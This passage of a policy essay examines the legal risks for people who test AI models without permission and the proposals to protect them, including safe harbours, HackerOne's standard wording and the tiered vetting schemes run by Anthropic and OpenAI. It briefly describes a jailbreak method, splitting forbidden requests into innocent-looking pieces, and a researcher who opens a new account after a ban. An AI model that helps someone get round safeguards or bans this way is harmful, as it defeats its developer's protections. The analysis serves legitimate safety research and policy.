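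The existing exemption for security research does not protect researchers who test a hosted model without permission. It requires a lawfully acquired device or the consent of the system's owner, and they have neither.

The next proceeding is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. Anyone who did not propose an exemption by 24 August 2026 must wait for the next cycle.

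### Breach of contract

People who open an account agree to the developer's terms. If those terms forbid jailbreaking, a tester who jailbreaks the model has almost certainly breached them, even with a good reason. The Copyright Office could not change this because, as a lawyer for the opponents said at the hearing, it "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler observe that claims for breach of contract and trespass to chattels have begun to fill the gap that *Van Buren* left. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone else's property, in this case the developer's servers. Courts usually require proof that the interference caused some harm, and a few thousand prompts are unlikely to harm a service built for millions of users.

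A contract claim is easier to prove but may not be worth much. Courts generally award damages to compensate for a loss, and a tester with a paid account has already paid for the prompts. The developer could try to recover what it spent investigating the account, or ask the court for an order to stop the testing, which could harm a research project more than a small award of damages would.

Even testers who win in court may have to pay for their defense. X, the social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected data from the site and published critical reports. X claimed breach of contract, among other things, and sought compensation for the loss of advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its speech, and X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for critics of AI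 companies, but the nonprofit still had to pay lawyers, so an unaffiliated researcher might give up a sound project after one threatening letter.

### Images of child sexual abuse

Testing an image model for child sexual abuse material carries a legal risk that the developer's permission does not remove. The tester may commit a crime by producing an image, even if the developer has waived its terms and promised not to sue.

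Under UK law, someone who tests whether a model can generate child sexual abuse imagery may commit an offence by inadvertently creating it, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Testing is needed because developers cannot confirm that a safeguard works without trying to defeat it. The problem is also growing. The foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, received 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

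A tester can look for warning signs without producing an illegal image. For example, a model that will generate nude adults and can also draw realistic children may be able to combine the two. This evidence is useful, but it does not show whether the model's safeguards would block a request for the combination.

The UK government proposed a testing defence in November 2025, in amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill. The defence would also apply to tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The clause lets ministers make regulations that create defences for people they have authorised, according to an explanatory document from the UK Parliament. It would therefore protect no one until ministers had made the regulations and authorised testers.

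The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. An independent researcher would get no protection unless they were designated too. The case for restricting who may test is strong here, because a defence open to anyone who claimed to be testing would give an excuse to people who simply want the images. In most other areas of AI testing, such a restriction would be a serious fault.

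US federal law also makes it a crime to produce or possess child sexual abuse material, including some computer-generated images. Its main defence for people who act in good faith covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That might help a tester who gets a single image by accident, but not a tester who sets out to measure how often a model produces them. There appears to be no federal equivalent of the testing defence proposed in the UK. The Justice Department's 2022 policy also does not help, because it covers only the hacking law.

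### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that one has no authority. The Act has no defence for good-faith research. A tester with a valid account can argue that the developer authorised them to send prompts, much as in the United States, but British courts do not have to follow *Van Buren*.

In May 2026 the government announced that it would reform the Act through its National Security Bill. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which drew on people briefed on the proposals, reported that the new defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without checking that it was real. The plans would do almost nothing for people who test AI models, because jailbreaking a model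 is not scanning and testers can confirm that a jailbreak works only by carrying it out.

The defence would also cover only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people have this accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector. Accredited testers would have to do the tests in person, and the government had not said whether they could use AI agents. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give cover to criminals. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, objected that such rules "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. Members of the House of Lords were still calling for reform that summer.

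EU countries have their own criminal laws, but a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets common rules. Member states must punish serious cases of unauthorised access that involve getting past a security measure. The directive's introductory text says that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, but a court might still have to decide whether a model's trained refusal is a "security measure".

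Belgium gives researchers more explicit protection. Since 2023, people may look for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's consent if they have no intent to harm, do no more than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's agreement before publishing. These rules suit a researcher who finds a chatbot leaking customer data better than one who finds it giving dangerous advice about fasting.

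### A ban, a second account and a published result

Suppose the unaffiliated researcher lives in the United States and splits forbidden requests into innocent-looking pieces to get them past a frontier model's safeguards. The developer notices and closes the account. The researcher opens another with a new email address and payment card, finishes the experiment and publishes the results. The developer's terms forbid both jailbreaking and evading a ban.

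| Step | Contract | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the model from the first account | Almost certainly a breach | Probably no violation | Probably no violation |
| Loses the account and stops | No new breach | No new access | No new circumvention |
| Opens a second account and continues | A second and clearer breach | Uncertain | Probably no violation |
| Publishes the results | Usually no new breach without a confidentiality agreement, but the article may prove the earlier ones | Publishing is not access | Probably no violation |

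Opening a second account after a ban carries the most legal risk. The closest precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that collected its users' data from Facebook, and it continued after Facebook sent it a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its IP address. A federal appeals court held that this continued access was "without authorization" under the CFAA, though it also said that breaking terms of use alone was not enough. A developer could argue that a ban, like the letter, withdraws authorization from a particular person.

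The researcher could reasonably reply that the developer offers accounts to almost anyone and that its own system issued the second one. An automated suspension notice may also be less definite than a lawyer's letter permanently barring someone from the service. A court could rule for either side. The researcher's position would be weaker after receiving such a letter, or after using a false name or another person's identity. Using a false identity would make good faith harder to prove and might support a claim of fraud.

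A federal prosecution seems unlikely. Getting past safeguards is close to ordinary security research, and the Justice Department's 2022 policy should protect the researcher if the work was careful and the findings were used to improve safety. A lawsuit is more plausible. The developer could sue for breach of contract and add a CFAA claim if it could show at least $5,000 in qualifying losses. A British researcher would face a greater criminal risk, because the Computer Misuse Act has no research defence and a ban makes it easier to prove that the researcher knew the access was unauthorised.

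Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen and, after he first reported his results, added a warning to its terms about legal action against users who try to infringe copyright. He opened two more accounts anyway to finish his project, and lost those too, along with his subscription fees. The U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence that the company had threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

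### Does the law deter research?

Researchers say they fear legal action, but there is little evidence of how much research this fear has stopped. In the Class 4 proceeding, the Copyright Office asked whether section 1201 in particular had deterred anyone and found no concrete examples. Academics said the law had a chilling effect separate from the risk of losing an account, but the Office thought their statements too vague, especially because it doubted that a claim under section 1201 would succeed. NTIA was more willing to accept the academics' statements.

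In the best example from that record, the study *MasterKey* left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions. It did not mention the law as a reason. *MasterKey* also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble.

The Office pointed to several other published studies of jailbreaking as a sign that researchers could do this work. These studies show that many researchers go ahead, but not how many gave up, because a student whose university lawyer advises against a project will rarely publish a paper about it.

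In a 2020 survey for a campaign to reform Britain's Computer Misuse Act, 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution, Computer Weekly reported. That worry may lead someone to drop a project, take more care or change nothing. Industry bodies told The Record that some British firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. This is better evidence because it concerns what firms do rather than how they feel, but it comes from groups that want the law changed and is about conventional security work. A firm with an office abroad can move a project there, which a researcher working alone usually cannot do.

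## What would a safe harbour protect, and what would testers owe in return?

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 other researchers proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their released models in good faith, and not to close those testers' accounts. The promises would cover research into any flaw, including any output that a usage policy forbids. In return, testers would accept duties that software companies already place on people who look for security holes.

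### The legal promise and the technical promise

Under the legal promise, a developer would not sue, or threaten to sue, a tester who followed its vulnerability disclosure policy. It would make no claim under section 1201 and would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would also waive any term or usage rule that prohibited the test, but only for the research. If someone else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

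Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the developer must not be the only judge of good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith in their promises to security researchers. Such a promise gives little protection to a tester whose findings embarrass the company, because the company can withdraw it by deciding that the tester acted in bad faith.

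The technical promise is weaker, since the developer would only have to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would agree never to limit research on the grounds that the results might be against its interests. It would also offer an access programme with independent and timely review, hear appeals, and restore accounts it had wrongly penalised. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous.

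Neither promise would relax a model's safeguards or give testers access to anything unreleased. Testers would test the same model the public uses and would still have to get past its refusals.

### What testers would owe

Testers would have to stay within the systems the developer lists as in scope, respect privacy, and avoid disrupting services or destroying data. A tester who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. Testers would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would break the law.

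An experienced bug hunter would find most of this familiar. The penetration-testing firm might find it harder to comply, because the safe harbour would require it to tell the model's developer about flaws in the model, while its contract with the online shop probably makes its findings confidential. Before it started testing, the firm would need the shop to agree to that disclosure.

To meet the duty to report, testers also need to know where to send their reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many AI researchers did not know about the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic run. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a tester who attaches such an image as evidence may be distributing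 it illegally. A fair developer would therefore forgive a late or misdirected report if the tester had made an honest attempt.

### Judging conduct or approving people

Someone has to decide which testers deserve protection. They can decide after the test, based on what the tester did, or before it, based on who the tester is and what they plan to do.

Longpre and colleagues took the first approach for their legal promise, following a proposal for research on social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published that proposal in January 2022 as a draft bill to protect researchers and journalists who study the platforms. An earlier dispute with Facebook had shown why they might need protection. In 2020 Facebook ordered two New York University researchers to shut down a browser plug-in through which volunteers shared the adverts they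 saw. When the two refused, Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from its tools for studying political adverts.

Under the Knight First Amendment Institute's bill, nobody could sue or prosecute a person for collecting certain information from a platform if the project's purpose was to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and the researcher took reasonable measures to protect users' privacy and did not place a material burden on the platform's operation. Anyone whose project met these conditions could rely on the bill, with or without formal credentials. The Institute chose not to require credentials because people without them do much useful research, "researcher" and "journalist" are hard to define, and a platform or government that could define them could use the definition to exclude its critics.

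A court would decide whether a project qualified, and the researcher would have to prove that it did. The main drawback of judging conduct afterwards is that researchers have to guess what the rules allow, and they find out whether they were right only if somebody sues. An approval letter might be more useful than a good defence to an unaffiliated researcher without a lawyer.

The approach also suits research on social media better than some tests of AI models. Someone who collects public posts for a bad purpose is mostly collecting what other users can already see, and a court can order them to delete it. But if a model correctly explains how to produce a nerve agent, no court order can remove that knowledge from the person who read it. The case for approving testers beforehand is therefore strongest for the few subjects where a single answer could do great harm, and much weaker for bias,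 bad medical advice or harmful replies to teenagers.

Protecting testers' accounts raises a different problem, because a developer has to decide what to do with a suspicious account long before a court could rule. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this, and would accept a combination of them.

The first is to let outside bodies approve researchers. A university, nonprofit or government body would receive its own API keys, choose which researchers could use them and answer for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest a pilot through the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme through which AI developers already give credits to researchers. Meta had shared social-media data with outside academics in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement would work badly if developers chose only a few partners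 or left out their critics. A university's lawyers could also become as cautious as the developer's, because the university would be responsible for misuse.

The second is to review suspensions through a fair appeals process. To make this easier, researchers would register each project before starting, giving their names, affiliation, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they expected to raise. If the developer's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a registration. Without one, they could suspend the account. If they found one, they would check three things:

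- whether the account belonged to someone at a recognised research institution
- whether the violations fitted the registered topic and dates
- whether the researcher had broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without telling the developer first

A developer that still had concerns could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed time such as 30 days.

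This would greatly help the university group. Staff who saw thousands of messages about starvation and suicide could match them to a registered study within minutes. But the unaffiliated researcher would fail the first check, despite eight years of bug reports. The technical promise would therefore mostly protect people at recognised institutions, even though the legal promise would cover anyone who behaved well. Longpre and colleagues would count nonprofits such as EleutherAI as recognised institutions, and one of them might vouch for the researcher, but it would be taking a risk for a stranger.

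Over 350 researchers and advocates signed the open letter that accompanied the proposal. Researchers would also need approval for access under the letter's approach. The signatories asked companies to use "independent reviewers to moderate researchers' evaluation applications", as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). They wanted to stop companies from selecting their own evaluators, but did not ask for selection to end.

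### HackerOne's standard wording

In January 2026, HackerOne turned the legal promise into a standard text that any organisation on its platform can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The tester must try to avoid harm to individuals and the public, and the results must serve mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users.

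This definition covers much more than security holes. It would cover the university group, since a chatbot that encourages a teenager to fast is producing an unintended outcome. The condition about users is narrower, because the people a model harms do not always use it. If an employer's model rejects older applicants, a study that exposes this helps the applicants, who are not users of the system, so a company could argue that the study falls outside the definition.

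An organisation that adopts the statement makes three promises:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any of its terms or usage rules that might interfere.
- It will not sue the tester or report them, even for bypassing technological measures that protect the system.
- If someone else sues, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, provided the tester asks and the organisation has the information.

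The promises cover research that testers do on the organisation's own systems and report while the programme is active. The wording does not clearly protect unreported work, so a researcher who finds that the safeguards hold would be wise to report that too. HackerOne also lists conduct that may not count as good faith: withholding findings until someone pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, and copying a model to build a competing product. It advises testers who are unsure to ask first.

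The text doesn't guarantee that a tester's account will stay open. A company that had waived its rule against jailbreaking would struggle to justify banning a tester for jailbreaking, but it might have other grounds. OpenAI's terms, for example, let the company close an account if its use could cause a risk of harm.

HackerOne goes further in its guidance on safe harbours, telling organisations not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection from work that has already qualified. If the two sides can't agree, HackerOne says they should look to best practices and standards. These are good rules, but the statement itself does not include them, so a tester might have difficulty enforcing them. HackerOne also explains that adopting the statement does not add any system to a programme's scope, so a company could adopt it and still leave its chatbot out.

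The number of organisations that have adopted the statement is unclear, because HackerOne named none when it announced the framework and a tester has to look for a badge on each programme's page. The announcement mentions Anthropic only as a customer, and Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. OpenAI takes security reports through Bugcrowd, a rival platform, where HackerOne's setting has no effect. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment. Unless frontier developers adopt it, the framework mainly helps people who test products that other companies have built with AI, and those companies cannot authorise tests of a model they do not own.

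### Asking Congress to act

Voluntary promises depend on companies wanting to make them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. All three had also worked on the original proposal, and in the memo they asked Congress for two changes.

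The first concerned a bug bounty that Congress had already ordered the Defense Department to create for AI models it was bringing into its operations. The bounty covered only security vulnerabilities, and the memo included draft wording to add "unsafe model behaviors". Where appropriate, the department's contracts would have to allow participation in the bounty. This is a clever way to get permission, because a developer that wanted the department's business would have to accept the testing. But the bounty would cover only the models the department used, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

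The second change was to extend legal protection to research on generative AI, in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act or another bill. The senators who drafted that Act had copied the Knight First Amendment Institute's safe harbour almost word for word, so it covered only social media. Adding AI companies to the list of platforms would not be enough, because the draft protects people who collect public information and details of adverts, and a chatbot's private reply is neither. The Federal Trade Commission could add other kinds of information, but only if collecting them would not unduly burden users' privacy.

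The draft does protect "research accounts", which researchers create to see how a platform treats different kinds of people. That would suit the university group very well, since an account in the name of an invented teenager who has stopped eating is much the same. But such a law would not protect the penetration-testing firm, because it works for a client and does not aim to inform the public.

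Even a strong law of this kind would leave bans in place. The Knight First Amendment Institute's bill would let platforms keep their technical barriers and build new ones, but would protect researchers who got around them. In 2025, Stanford HAI went further, saying policymakers should mandate both the legal and the technical safe harbour if companies did not adopt them voluntarily.

### Do the objections hold?

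The most common objection to a safe harbour is that a company cannot tell good-faith uses from bad-faith ones. Facebook gave this reason years before the AI proposal. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the company to exempt public-interest research from its terms, and Facebook considered the request for months before refusing. An AI developer has more reason to worry, since attackers do sometimes pose as researchers.

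Supporters reply that a false claim would gain an attacker nothing, because the protection depends on what the person did. They are right about the legal promise. Someone who used a model to plan a poisoning could not show that they had worked carefully, reported their work, or acted for the sake of safety. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service would deter few such people anyway.

The reply is weaker for accounts. If a developer leaves a suspicious account open while it checks a registration, an impostor can use that time to get more answers. Requiring registration and a recognised employer reduces the risk but shuts out people like the unaffiliated researcher. A developer could shut out fewer of them by applying the strictest checks only to subjects such as biological weapons. Klyman and colleagues went too far when they wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety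 risks". In the original paper, Longpre and colleagues were more careful. They expected the benefits to outweigh the risks but said that the question needed more empirical study.

The Institute also answered Facebook by pointing out that US law lets medical researchers use sensitive health records. This shows that the law can separate good uses from bad ones. But a review board usually has to approve a project before researchers can use identifiable records without patients' consent, so medicine is a better precedent for approving research beforehand than for judging it afterwards.

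Supporters accept a second objection, that a company's promise cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. Longpre and colleagues state that their legal promise covers only civil liability, and HackerOne warns that its statement does not bind third parties. The promise would still reduce the risk of prosecution for hacking, because that crime depends on whether the access was authorised, and the system's owner would have authorised it in writing. It would not protect someone whose test produced an illegal image. Prosecutors could reduce that risk with a policy like the Justice Department's for security research, but guaranteed protection might require a statute.

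Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day, so vagueness alone does not make "good faith" unworkable. In software security, though, a court can look to decades of practice to see what a careful tester does. AI researchers have not agreed on such practices, and Longpre and colleagues found that fellow researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts that worked. HackerOne's advice to look to best practices is therefore less useful for a jailbreak than for a stolen password. Better answers are registration, which creates a dated record of what the tester meant to do, and review by someone who does not work for the developer, but HackerOne's statement provides for neither.

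The last objection, that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, is the hardest to answer. HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal protects finished work, but it would not let a researcher complete a two-year study after the company had withdrawn its promise. In early 2024 OpenAI responded to a draft of the safe-harbour proposal by extending its legal promise to "academic model safety research", as Longpre and colleagues reported with approval, but its current usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". Even if the earlier promise still stands, a cautious researcher could not rely on it for a study that OpenAI had not asked for. A developer could meet part of this objection by promising that changes would not apply to projects already registered. A law would meet it more fully, although Congress could repeal it.

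### What the three testers would get

None of the proposals would relax a model's safeguards or give the university group the developer's records of real conversations. The table assumes that the relevant company or legislature has adopted each proposal.

| Proposal | Unaffiliated researcher | Penetration-testing firm | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal promise by the developer (2024) | No lawsuit from the developer | No lawsuit from the developer, if the shop lets the firm report flaws to it | No lawsuit from the developer |
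| Technical promise by the developer (2024) | Little, unless a recognised institution vouches for the researcher | Little, because a commercial firm is unlikely to count as a research institution | Good protection against a ban for a registered study |
| Social-media bill as drafted (2022) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (2026) | No lawsuit from the adopter; no explicit protection against a ban | Protection for tests of the shop's own software if the shop adopts it, but not of the developer's model | No lawsuit over tests for harmful advice; no explicit protection against a ban |
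| Wider Defense Department bounty (2024) | Permission to test the department's models, and possibly payment | The same, but no help with the shop's assistant | Permission to test for harmful advice, but only in the department's models |
| Social-media bill extended to AI (2024) | Protection from lawsuits and prosecution if the definitions cover jailbreaking; none against a ban | Probably nothing, because the work is for a client | Protection from lawsuits and prosecution for using invented identities; none against a ban |

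## How do tiered vetting schemes decide whom to trust?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide whom to trust mainly by checking who applicants are, whom they work for and how well they protect their accounts. For the higher tiers, applicants may also have to prove their skill. Both companies built their schemes for people who use a model to do security or biology work. No published tier lets an outsider test the model's own safeguards.

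### Anthropic's three tiers

Because attackers and defenders use the same skills, Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Until October, the company made exceptions through two schemes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to a group of organisations that secure the most critical software, and an earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other models for vetted professionals. Anthropic then combined the two into three tiers. These were the rules in early December 2026:

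| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitating attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
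| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

Even the lowest tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic doesn't offer to everyone. The tiers differ in what the models will help with. Specialized Access is for teams that attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to transfer money. All applicants, even those that run a power grid, must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

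Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule won't catch attackers who don't state their intent.

### Identity and purpose

Applicants first choose whether to verify as an individual or a business, and Anthropic counts universities and nonprofits as businesses. An individual needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its account owners or administrators applies for everyone.

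Applicants then describe their security work. For Defense Access, this description is the main evidence of purpose, and Anthropic doesn't ask for certificates or past findings. A reviewer can compare the description with what is publicly known about the applicant but must take much of it on trust.

Approval at first covers only what Anthropic calls internal use (work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure). Internal use also includes bug bounty research that people do independently rather than for a client. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs further approval for each service it offers. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week, and it can remove a firm that starts serving clients without approval.

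### Skill and security

For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one of the following, in its own name:

- a recent CVE credit
- authority to issue CVE numbers
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association
- a recognised accreditation for security testing

A smaller firm with none of these can still apply if it registered as a business at least a year ago, publishes information about its testing services and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a client reference, or a redacted test report or statement of work, from the past 12 months.

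Anthropic asks for more from a company's in-house red team, including proof that the company has a security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The company must name the team and its lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show the team's skill through certificates, public work or a redacted test report. Government red teams face similar requirements but don't have to prove that their organisation has a security programme.

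Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This preference makes forgery harder but also favours testers whose achievements appear in registries.

Applicants for every tier must also confirm that they have certain security controls, because someone who steals an honest firm's password can do as much harm as a dishonest firm. Microsoft accused the group it sued in 2024 of using stolen customer credentials. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone isn't enough to log in, and API keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.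 Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

Anthropic largely relies on applicants' word for these controls. Its console enforces some of them by keeping a workspace inactive until the settings comply, but it cannot verify whether a firm ran its background checks.

### After the decision

An organisation that applies for an upper tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. On an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Such a mistake does less harm when the wait is short, provided the applicant can work out what was missing.

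An approved organisation has to assign access to particular users. In the upper two tiers, it can add only members of the team named in its application. If an organisation using Anthropic's console exceeds its user limit, all its users lose access until it is back within the limit.

Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, including records of sensitive security work, so that it can look for misuse. By default, its staff must also be able to review automated warnings. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models can keep it for internal work.

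Approval appears to have no fixed term, so participants don't have to reapply every year. They also aren't guaranteed access for any set period, because Anthropic can withdraw it over a policy violation.

### Grounds for refusal

In October, Anthropic gave five kinds of reason why an organisation might not get access:

- **The nature of its work.** Anthropic built the programme for defence, and an organisation whose main business is something else may not be eligible. Authorised attacks count as defence, since testing firms can get Red Team Access.
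- **Verification.** Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
- **Its environment.** Anthropic considers local law, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and the risk that someone will compel the organisation to hand over access.
- **Its customers.** Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.
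- **The tier.** Anthropic asks for more at higher tiers and reviews every organisation that applies for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

An applicant can fix poor evidence or weak security, but a small firm can't change the laws of the country it works in. Anthropic has a good reason to consider this third ground, since a tester's honesty offers little protection against a court order or a threat. But it means that an honest and highly skilled tester could fail because of what a government might force them to do later.

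The US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access raises a similar difficulty for foreign applicants. Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad, but it did not publish the government's criteria. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without new approval for current models.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April the company began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In June it launched Daybreak, a wider collection of security tools and projects that included Trusted Access, according to TechRadar's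 *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI later added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and now describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber program.

OpenAI's Blue tier is for defensive work and its Red tier is for authorised attacks. As with Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Blue, though OpenAI says some may have Red access as an exception. Blue gives individuals less than Anthropic's Defense Access does, because it doesn't relax the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Red relaxes those safeguards and also includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. Organisations with Red access need further approval to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

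OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. Someone who turns off the required account security can lose approval and must verify their identity again. If an applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may never learn why they failed. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual accounts, apologised and told the owners to apply again.

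Organisations go through a different process. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, they fill in an application form, the identity company Persona checks that the business is genuine, and OpenAI then reviews whether it is suitable. OpenAI decides separately whether the organisation qualifies for Red. Red users must log in through single sign-on, and by default programs can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects.

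OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Applicants will find its decisions harder to predict than decisions based on Anthropic's list of accepted evidence. Large companies can satisfy the last factor most easily because they protect so many people. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 17 companies. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others were well-known technology or security companies. These were only the first participants, so later ones may be more varied.

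OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and that it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

### Access for biologists

The companies are more restrictive about biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. They may use the models only for work described in the approved application, such as developing vaccines or analysing genetic data.

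The form also asks whether the organisation has a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who monitors access. A participant must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else makes a successful claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. A university's lawyers might accept these terms for a vaccine project with a large budget but hesitate over a student's experiment.

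OpenAI offers its most capable biology models separately, through GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The models available to these institutions give more detailed answers on subjects where knowledge could be used for good or harm, but still refuse to help with weapons.

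Anthropic's scheme for biologists was at an earlier stage in August 2026. Claude Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and biologists and chemists had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants.

Carter and Butchello (2026) proposed a more general approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They drew on interviews with developers, funders and other experts. The framework covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that design proteins, rather than general chatbots. The checks depend on the tool's risk and on whether the user can download it or only send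 it requests through an API.

| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

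A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1, while one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on how variants behave might be at level 4. API users face lighter checks than people who download a model, because the developer can monitor API use and refuse suspicious requests. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

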